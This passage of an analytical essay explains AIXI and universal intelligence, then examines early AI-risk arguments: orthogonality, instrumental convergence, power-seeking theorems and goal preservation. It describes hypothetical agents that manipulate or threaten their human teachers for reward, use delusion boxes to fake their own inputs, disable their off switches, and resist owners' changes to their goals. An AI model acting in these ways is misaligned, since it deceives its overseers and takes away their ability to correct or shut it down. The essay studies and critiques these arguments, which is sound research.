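aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

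That last sum is the world model. Each program q is a complete candidate environment that takes the agent's actions and prints the resulting observations and rewards. U is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. For each possible future, the sum includes every program that reproduces AIXI's experience so far and then produces that future. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI learns by discarding programs that its experience contradicts.

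Ray Solomonoff devised the weights, known as *Solomonoff's prior*, in the 1960s for predicting sequences. They are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number, while 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Solomonoff's prior keeps both rules but gives the longer one less weight.

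The square brackets in the formula contain the sum of the rewards in a possible future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end of AIXI's life. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. Shannon's chess program also alternates between two operations, but it assumes the worst reply, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average. AIXI searches to the end of its life, so it needs no evaluation function.

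### Two environments and two routes

Suppose only two programs fit the delivery robot's history. Both predict that taking coffee along the corridor earns a reward of 0.5, but the laboratory route earns nothing in the 3-bit program "locked" and 1 in the 5-bit program "unlocked". Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so after rescaling the robot gives "locked" a probability of 0.8 and "unlocked" a probability of 0.2.

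With two deliveries left, if the robot uses the corridor first, it learns nothing, because both programs predict a reward of 0.5. Its best second choice is then the corridor again, for a total reward of 1, so this option scores 1 × (1/8 + 1/32) = 5/32. If the robot tries the laboratory first, it either gets nothing and switches to the corridor, for a total of 0.5, or gets 1 and repeats the route, for a total of 2. This option scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/32 = 4/32, so the robot chooses the corridor. Dividing both scores by the total weight, 5/32, gives expected rewards of 1.0 and 0.8.

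| Deliveries left | Expected reward from always using the corridor | Expected reward from trying the laboratory first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Corridor |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | Laboratory |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Laboratory |

With five or more deliveries left, the robot tries the door because it has enough time to benefit from what it learns, even though the formula contains no explicit rule for exploring. The real AIXI would weigh infinitely many programs, including ones in which the door is locked only on certain days.

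### Intelligence as earning reward

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well only in environments that consist of chess.

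Legg and Hutter's measure uses a reward signal to tell an agent its goal, much as a trainer uses treats. They rejected building the goal in because that would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in language because that fails even with dogs and cats. The agent's goal is fixed in that it always seeks reward, but what earns reward depends on the environment.

This definition equates intelligence with success at obtaining whatever reward an environment provides. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their argument does not apply to an agent with its own objective. A robot that skilfully stacked blocks in every environment, whatever the reward was for, would be visibly competent but score badly.

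*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those environments.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, offer a different justification, in the tradition of Ramsey, von Neumann and Savage. They consider an agent that accepts or rejects bets whose payoffs depend on which program generates its data. One axiom requires the agent to accept the sum of any two bets it would accept separately. They prove that an agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it assigned a probability to each program. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, whereas this one derives only probabilities, because the payoffs are already numbers. A further principle, time consistency, keeps the agent's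 choice of program stable as evidence arrives, provided the reward structure stays the same.

### Where AIXI's goal is

AIXI's only built-in objective is to maximise its expected total reward. This objective is the same for every AIXI, and nothing in the formula can change it. A more specific goal, such as making paperclips, has to come from whatever generates the reward, whereas popular accounts of dangerous AI picture such a goal stored in the agent next to its model of the world. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that he separated reward from the rest of the input because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

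AIXI's beliefs about what earns reward are part of the programs q, which print rewards and observations together. In a Markov decision process, a user can change the reward without changing the transition probabilities. AIXI has no separate goal that a user can edit. If an office worker now wants tea, she has to start rewarding AIXI for bringing it, and AIXI has to learn this as it would learn that a door had been locked.

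AIXI therefore has no preferences about coffee, tea or anything else in the world. It values two futures with the same rewards equally, even if the coffee arrived in one and the worker's reward button jammed in the other. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a human teacher who supplies some of its reward, and expects it to manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more. He thinks it would probably not tamper with its reward system, the equivalent of taking drugs, because an early death would deprive it of later reward, but he leaves this question for further research.

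AIXI also has no model of itself as part of the world. In Hutter's formal setting, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols and cannot read or alter each other's working memory. A candidate program can predict that rewards will stop after the robot drives down the stairs, but it cannot represent the fact that they stop because the fall destroys the computer that chooses the robot's actions. Every candidate program is computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI.

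### Moving the goal inside the agent

In 2011 several researchers asked what would happen if the agent scored its history with its own utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) describes their work and adds his own design.

Daniel Dewey argued that agents trained by reward will alter their surroundings to get it, whether or not they do what their designers intended. He proposed a *value learner*, which has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given what the agent has observed. It scores a history h by

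Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. The worker's thanks might then raise the probability that she values coffee without being the thing the robot pursues. The designers fix the pool and the rule for updating the probabilities, while the agent's estimate of its goal changes as it learns.

If the robot scores each future by the utility functions that the evidence in that future would favour, it has a reason to manipulate the evidence. For example, it could ask a leading question that makes the worker appear to want water, which is easier to fetch than coffee. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats this shifting of evidence towards easily satisfied utility functions as a separate problem from agents tampering with their inputs.

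Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied tampering directly. They compared four kinds of agent, each given a *delusion box* that can replace any observation before the agent receives it.

| Agent | What earns utility | Does it use the delusion box, according to Ring and Orseau? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | The reward it receives | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a test, once | Yes |
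| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it had considered improbable | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement learner assigns to the box existing, and suppose that honest work with the box available earns 0.7 per cycle out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because it delivers the maximum reward whenever it exists. Not using it is worth at most 0.7P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Ring and Orseau wrote these arguments formally, but Hibbard notes that they are not complete proofs.

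The goal-seeking agent shows that building a goal into an agent is not enough. Its designers choose the test for whether the goal has been met, but the agent applies that test to its observations, so false observations can pass it just as true ones can.

Hibbard's remedy is to apply the utility function to the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns the model q that best explains its history. It then scores the history by

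u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them.

In one of his two examples, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is certain on three steps and guesses on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, its average falls to 0.5, so it does not use the box.

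Hibbard presents his two examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. Both agents earn utility by guessing, so blinding themselves directly lowers their scores. He acknowledges that an agent in a fully predictable environment would have no reason to keep observing it after learning an accurate model. Everitt and Hutter later concluded more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on the delusion.

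The design also needs a link between the goal and the model. The designers write the goal before the agent learns its model, so they can only give a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

Orseau and Ring also considered agents that can rewrite their own programs. Hibbard proved that such an agent would not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that the discount on later utility is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every possible replacement by its present utility function, and no replacement can be strictly better by that measure than the program that already maximises it. This holds even if the goal is not a sensible one,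 so an agent whose utility is its reward would also keep that utility function and go on using the delusion box.

### Computability and the choice of machine

Nobody can run AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually reproduce a given history. Some programs run forever, and there is no general way to know whether they will produce more output. AIXI is only *limit-computable*, which means that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to know when it has settled.

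Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t. It needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

The choice of universal machine creates a different problem, which more computing power would not solve. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an unopened box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A binary code whose first digit separates vegetables from fruit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and orange 1/4 each. A code with one letter per object gives each a probability of 1/3.

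For prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains that switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But a predictor sees the next item in the sequence whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In the coffee example, the robot tries the laboratory only if the number of deliveries left exceeds 2^d, where d is how many bits longer "unlocked" is than "locked". There, d was 2, so the threshold was four deliveries. On a machine where d was 20, the robot would need more than a million deliveries left. Otherwise it would use the corridor for its whole life, and its experience would never correct the prior.

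Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also show that if the intelligence measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that their findings undermine all the existing optimality results for AIXI. One could allow only priors defined by a universal machine that a standard reference machine can simulate with a short program, but Leike points out that someone then has to choose the reference machine.

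By definition, AIXI still earns the highest expected reward under its own prior. The universal machine is an adjustable parameter that can determine how the agent behaves, although Hutter described the 2003 version of the theory as having no such parameters.

### Small games

Veness, Ng and colleagues published the first computationally feasible approximation in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). They replaced the sum over all programs with context-tree weighting, a data-compression technique that predicts the next symbol from recent ones by averaging over many models. They estimated the alternating sums and maxima with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of sampled search that AlphaZero later used.

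The same program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a much simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 Hutter thought a variant could learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s, but the best-known results on such games came from neural networks, including MuZero. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the intelligence measure is also difficult to turn into a practical test because it is computable only in the limit.

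### AIXI as an end point, and agents that model themselves

AIXI now serves mainly as a theoretical upper limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place it at the top of a scale of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose team includes Hutter and Legg. It ranks above human-level systems and systems that outperform large groups of experts. They base the scale on the intelligence measure but do not calculate scores. They also caution that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

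Genewein and colleagues tentatively link AIXI to language models. Because compressing data well and predicting it well are closely related, they suggest that training a very large network to predict internet text can be viewed as approximating universal prediction with limited resources. The AIXI recipe would then add explicit planning. They write that it is an open question whether models that developers adjust with rewards already plan implicitly, and they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also acknowledge that modern AI owes little to the theory of AIXI and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

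They also list AIXI's inability to think about itself as a shortcoming and cite a proposed remedy, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). In this proposal, the agent's hypotheses describe whole *universes* that contain both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its actions become evidence about the world, including about other agents like itself.

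The change matters in a game between two copies of one agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the world holds the other's move fixed and defects, since it then gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If it expects the copy to match its choice only with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so it cooperates when p exceeds 5/7. Like Jeffrey's theory, this reasoning ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that the action had been taken.

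Meulemans and colleagues keep Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which favours universes with similar agents because one description can serve for several of them. They use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to widen the set of hypotheses so that it can include universes containing equally powerful agents, which lets the agents predict one another without an endless regress. They prove that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe converge to a stable pattern of play, in which each does approximately the best it can given its own beliefs. These agents are still reinforcement learners, so whatever generates the reward determines what they pursue.

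## What the first AI-risk arguments took from these designs

While Hutter was developing AIXI as a theory of the best possible agent, other writers were asking whether people could safely live alongside a very capable one. To answer, they had to describe such an agent, and three early texts did so using ideas that also appear in GPS, STRIPS and expected-utility theory.

### Yudkowsky's supergoals

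In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, set out how to build an AI that would benefit people. The goal-directed mind he describes holds one image of the actual world and another of the desired world, and it picks actions that make "the projected future of world-plus-action" match the desired one. GPS had also compared a present object with a desired one, and STRIPS had also predicted the results of its actions.

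He illustrates the separation of goals from beliefs with a sponge.

| | Believes that water wets a sponge and fire burns it | Believes that fire wets a sponge and water burns it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a wet sponge | Puts it in water | Sets it on fire |
| Wants a burnt sponge | Sets it on fire | Puts it in water |

The goal and the belief can each change without the other. Someone who sees the sponge go into the water cannot tell which of two pairs of goal and belief led to it. Ramsey solved this problem by asking about many choices.

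Yudkowsky calls a terminal goal a *supergoal* and an instrumental goal a *subgoal*. A subgoal is desirable because of what it is likely to bring about. In his example, doing A is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, and event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. This method is closer to Feldman and Sproull's planner than to STRIPS, whose subgoals have no numerical values. With enough computing power, he adds, a mind could do without subgoals and predict how far each action would fulfil its supergoals.

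He doesn't credit any particular planner, so the link to these designs is a resemblance, but he did notice it. He tells readers not to worry about the "classical-AI look" of his diagram, because a box labelled "Goal B" may stand for a complex of memories and experiences rather than a data structure.

He also did not want the goal to be fixed. He thought that programmers would almost certainly make mistakes in specifying it, and he looked for a design that could recover from them. Yudkowsky (1999) had already contrasted two imaginary AIs in the mailing-list message *Comparative AI disasters*. The one he assigned to Nick Bostrom starts with the goal "maximize joy" in memory and never has to justify it, while Yudkowsky's own starts with an interim goal system. But he assumed that designers could choose the content of supergoals. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote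 that past a certain level of intelligence, designers can specify an AI's supergoals but not its subgoals.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro begins with a chess-playing robot and argues that it would be dangerous without very careful design. He gave a short version of the argument at a conference that March. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by "taking actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish that goal". The definition applies whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Russell and Norvig also ignored internal design when they defined a rational agent, but they evaluated the agent by an outside judge's performance measure, whereas Omohundro's definition refers to the system's own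 goal.

In a talk abstract on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro traces the "rational economic agent" to von Neumann's work on microeconomics and calls the idea central to the design of modern AI. From this agent he derives several *drives*, which Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) defines as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Under these drives, a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It will also copy itself to other machines, take resources, improve its own program and protect its goal.

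In the talk, Omohundro cites the theorem that an agent must behave *as if* it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation, a claim that is in dispute. Soon afterwards he says it is critical to have the utility function "explicitly represented", which makes the function a component of the system rather than a description of its behaviour. No representation theorem supports that step, but he argues for it separately. A system that can rewrite its own program will expect its later versions to do the same, so it should state its present goals clearly if those versions are to serve them. If its designers left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, the system would have to work out what the goal was and write it down.

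In the classical designs, engineers kept the goal separate from the rest of the system. Omohundro argues that a machine may make this separation itself. His argument requires that the machine can already predict the effects of rewriting itself and rank them by a goal it has not yet made explicit, and his talk describes no program that has done so.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, rejects Omohundro's argument, which it takes to be about AIs like those that already exist. The objection is right for a program like Shannon's. Its subprograms list only legal chess moves, and its model of the world contains a board but no plug, so it could not plan to stop anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro said his conclusions covered the systems discussed at the conference, but only once they became sufficiently powerful.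 His robot has a chess program's goal but a far larger world model, which includes its owner, the internet and its own hardware. The danger he describes depends on that larger model as much as on the goal.

### Bostrom's final goals

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the arguments their best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends analysis was the main method of GPS, but he does not cite GPS or any other planner. He compares his claim that intelligence and goals are independent to the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. He credits Omohundro with pioneering work on shared instrumental goals but thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because people have no drive to fill out their tax returns even though doing so helps with many of their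 other goals. He cites Russell and Norvig's textbook only on the value of information.

Bostrom's examples of final goals include calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely and maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe that the agent can affect. The calculation of pi never ends, and a paperclip maximiser can always try to make one more. By contrast, the box-fetching goal that a user gave STRIPS was complete once a box was in room R1. In this respect his agents resemble those in Markov decision processes and AIXI, which accumulate reward for as long as they run.

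### Orthogonality

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting results and finding means to ends.
2. The same skill can serve any end.
3. Therefore a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.

Premise 2 is the one inherited from these designs, because it treats the goal as separable from the abilities that serve it. The delivery robot and the Markov decision process satisfy it for any goal that can be defined over their states, and STRIPS satisfies it for any goal that its formulas can express.

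Armstrong gives the strongest defence of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose program contains a utility function, since someone could replace that function with another. Many possible designs have no such function, so he does not rely on this case and tries to defend the thesis for those designs too. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to consult.

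One of Armstrong's arguments uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary AI with some goal G. The ordinary AI would use the Oracle to predict the result of each available action, then take the one that best served G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies orthogonality must also deny that an Oracle is possible. Another of his designs joins a capable AI that has a strong goal of surviving to a simple subroutine that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the AI if progress stops. G can be anything the subroutine can measure.

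Armstrong also considers the rival view that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He quotes a commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Someone who builds a machine to pursue G would try to stop its goals from drifting. If the rival view were right, every such attempt would fail, even when the builder knew about the danger.

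The Oracle argument assumes a world model that can serve every goal, whereas the value-equivalent models that Grimm and colleagues studied may leave out what a new goal needs. This weakens any inference from Armstrong's thesis to a particular machine, because that machine's abilities might not survive a change of goal. It does not refute the thesis, which is about what kinds of agent could exist. Armstrong says that specific teams using specific methods will build the first AIs, and that they will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that an intelligent machine will not automatically have good goals.

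Two of the other designs also fit the premise imperfectly. Armstrong cites AIXI as a theoretical agent that works with any reward signal, but AIXI would pursue the signal itself rather than the paperclips the signal was supposed to track. Armstrong sets aside problems about measuring goals. He also thinks an intelligent agent could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. A BDI agent under Rao and Georgeff's rule of strong realism could not keep that goal, because it desires only what it believes to be an option.

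An older objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well. Bostrom replies that even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them. He also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom's reply works only if planning skill can grow without moral understanding, which his definition of intelligence allows but doesn't prove.

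### Instrumental convergence

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and resources. Leaving aside the protection of goals, the reasoning is:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting how well they serve its final goal.
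2. The goal extends into the future, and more can always be done for it.
3. For almost any such goal, an agent that stays in operation and has more resources can do more.
4. Therefore many intelligent agents will probably try to stay in operation and gain resources.

The argument takes its first two premises from these designs. Premise 1 is means-ends reasoning, which STRIPS also performs. STRIPS lacks premise 2, because its goal is met once the box has arrived, and batteries or spare robots are then of no further use.

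Even a robot with a limited task might have a reason to preserve itself. An article in Scientific American argues that a robot sent only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. A STRIPS planner would not find this plan, because it assumes that only its own actions change the world and so never predicts that someone will press the switch. It would also need an operator for disabling the switch. Any robot with that task has the incentive, but it can act on the incentive only if its world model includes interference and its search includes ways to prevent that interference.

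Bostrom argues that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition, for the same reason that an expected-utility maximiser might check again that the box was in R1. Suppose the agent has made the paperclips, assigns success a utility of 1, and is 99% sure it counted correctly. A check that cuts the chance of error tenfold raises expected utility by 0.009, and a second such check adds 0.0009. The gains never quite reach zero, so if checking doesn't lower its utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with. If each check lowers its utility by 0.001, it stops after the first. Bostrom's claim is conditional on there being no relevant drawback, which is a strong condition for a real machine.

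BDI agents show another way the conclusion can fail. OASIS had desires that extended into the future, such as landing every aircraft safely, but it chose from plans that people had written. A third runway would have helped it, but its library had no plan for acquiring one. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that can invent their own means.

Bostrom also qualifies his argument. He says an agent with good advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own, and he cites the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. Agents that arrive late may find that competitors have already taken the resources. His strongest conclusion, about unlimited expansion into space, applies to a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals.

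The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and asks whether rational choice still favours some kinds of action. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later.

Two examples show how random desires can produce a pattern. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a door that leads only to the kitchen and a door to a corridor, from which it can reach either the office or the mail room. If all six rankings of the three rooms are equally likely, the robot's favorite room lies beyond the corridor door in four of them, so it takes that door two-thirds of the time. Now suppose it can go to the kitchen, go to the office, or take a lift that is equally likely to stop at the mail room or the laboratory. If it values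 each of the four rooms at a random number between 0 and 1, the lift is the best choice 29% of the time, and the kitchen and the office are each best 35% of the time. The lift is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single one.

Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the biases he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The examples suggest why, since one robot in three still takes the door that closes off its options, and the calculation gives the others no reason to harm anyone.

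A defender can reply that the probabilities grow with the number of options. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, the robot would take it 99 times in 100, and a working machine may be able to bring about far more futures than one that is switched off. The defender can add that real goals are not random. People give machines tasks that require a working machine, which should make self-preservation more useful than Gallow's model implies. But people also set deadlines, budgets and limits on tasks, and those goals make self-preservation less useful. The dispute is then about which goals machines will have, and the thesis does not specify them.

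Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved general versions of the corridor example. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, like the six rankings of the three rooms. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems of this kind do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower people. In the corridor example, counting rankings gives a probability only if each ranking is equally likely, and a designer who wants coffee delivered does not choose a ranking at random. Keeping two rooms within reach is also a very mild form of power. The theorems do show that a machine can have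 a reason to avoid being shut down without having a peculiar goal.

### Goal preservation

Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an agent will normally resist changes to its final goal:

1. What an agent does later depends on the goal it has then.
2. The agent judges a possible change to its goal by the goal it has now.
3. A later self with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
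4. Therefore the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

Premise 2 is the inherited one. It applies the expected-utility formula to one more kind of option, changing the agent's own goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games and win 90% of them. Its owner wants to change its goal so that it spends half its time on checkers, which it would play equally well. It would then win 450 games of chess and 450 of checkers. That is 900 wins under the new goal but 450 under the present one, which counts only chess. The robot should therefore be willing to give up as many as 449 wins to keep its goal. Omohundro uses the same example without the numbers.

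An agent could satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory and never calculate whether to block a change to its goal. The axioms constrain how it ranks its options, but they do not require those options to include blocking such a change, or its world model to represent its goal as something that can change. Most of the classical designs lack that option, that representation, or both.

| Design | What happens when someone tries to change its goal |
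|---|---|
| STRIPS | It plans for the new formula. Its operators describe rooms and boxes, so no plan can protect the old one. |
| Shannon's chess program | It plays by the new evaluation function. |
| Open-minded BDI agent | It drops intentions that depended on the old desire. |
| Delivery robot with the user's order in its state | It follows the new order, but may try to influence which order it receives. |
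| AIXI | It learns that different things earn reward. It resists only if it expects less reward. |
| Hibbard's self-modifying agent | It keeps its utility function, under the conditions of his proof. |

AIXI has no goal content to protect. If the office worker starts rewarding tea instead of coffee, and tea is as easy to fetch, AIXI loses no reward. If the new scheme gives less reward, AIXI has a reason to interfere, but only to protect its reward. Only the agent in the last row fits the argument exactly, because it can rewrite its own program and ranks every rewrite by its current utility function.

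Even that agent may have a reason to change its goal. In his talk, Omohundro gives three cases. One is a utility function that refers to itself, for example by valuing time during which the stored function equals zero. Another is a function that takes up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting rarely used parts of it. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose that a thief could take the chess robot's spare battery, which would lose it 200 wins, and that pursuing the thief would lose it 50 more. A robot that cares only about winning would let him go, and a thief who knew this would take the battery. If the robot adds a strong desire for revenge and lets the thief inspect its program, he stays away, and the robot keeps the 200 wins it would have lost with its old goal.

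Bostrom includes the same cases in broader categories and adds one in which other parties care what the agent's goals are. Hibbard's proof rules out the thief case by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program. That assumption may often fail for a machine that deals with people or other machines, so these exceptions may be less unusual than Omohundro's phrase "odd cases" suggests. However, they do not make the agent easier for its owner to correct, because the agent accepts only changes that serve its existing goal.

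Bostrom also mentions people who decide to have a child they do not yet value much, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that some of them have a further final goal of becoming that kind of person. This keeps the argument intact, but only by adding a goal whenever someone welcomes a change of goals. Adding a goal in the same way reconciled expected-utility theory with shoppers who drive across town for a large percentage discount.

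Omohundro argued on Self-Aware Systems that because rational systems resist having their goals changed, people must build in compassionate and altruistic values from the beginning. He proposed starting with deliberately limited machines that place a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances and on getting human approval for changes to themselves, then using them to help design less limited ones. If a machine works more like STRIPS or an open-minded BDI agent, its owner can correct a mistaken goal later by entering a new one.

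## Whether coherence pushes an agent toward a fixed utility function

Nobody wrote a utility function into Pengi, the aircraft agents of OASIS or the delivery robot with four rules. The arguments about self-preservation and goal protection would not apply to such systems unless something gave them a stable ranking of outcomes. A *coherence argument* is an attempt to show that capable agents will come to have one. According to this argument, a trader can lead an agent with conflicting preferences into losses it could have avoided. A capable agent or its developers will therefore remove the conflict, and the agent will end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its internal design.

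### A slice of pizza and a penny

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts because of its own preferences and that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and then the onion with mushroom, and she accepts both times. She is back to a mushroom slice and has lost a penny. After 100 rounds she would have lost a dollar.

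The pump works only under several conditions:

- She prefers pineapple to mushroom by enough to pay a penny.
- She would rather keep the penny than lose it for nothing.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout the trades.
- A mushroom slice is the same outcome for her whatever happened before it arrived.
- Somebody knows her preferences and can offer the trades.
- She judges each offer by itself, without thinking about the next one.

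Without the last condition, she would know all the offers in advance, see that accepting the onion leads to mushroom, and keep the pineapple. But a different sequence of offers can make even a customer who looks ahead lose money. First, she can pay a penny for the mushroom slice and leave. If she declines, she can take an onion slice and leave. If she declines that too, she chooses between pineapple and mushroom, both free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would choose pineapple at the last step, so she would take the onion at the second step, because she prefers it to pineapple. Declining the first offer therefore means getting onion, and she prefers mushroom to onion even at the cost of a penny. She pays, although she could have had the mushroom slice free by declining twice and then choosing it.

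### From circles to quantities

Omohundro gives the example of a person with circular preferences, who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky repeats the example. In a 2007 paper, Omohundro claimed to derive the expected-utility theorem from the assumption that an agent has no such vulnerabilities, without assuming the theorem's axioms. His argument that machines will protect their goals starts from a utility function of the kind the theorem describes.

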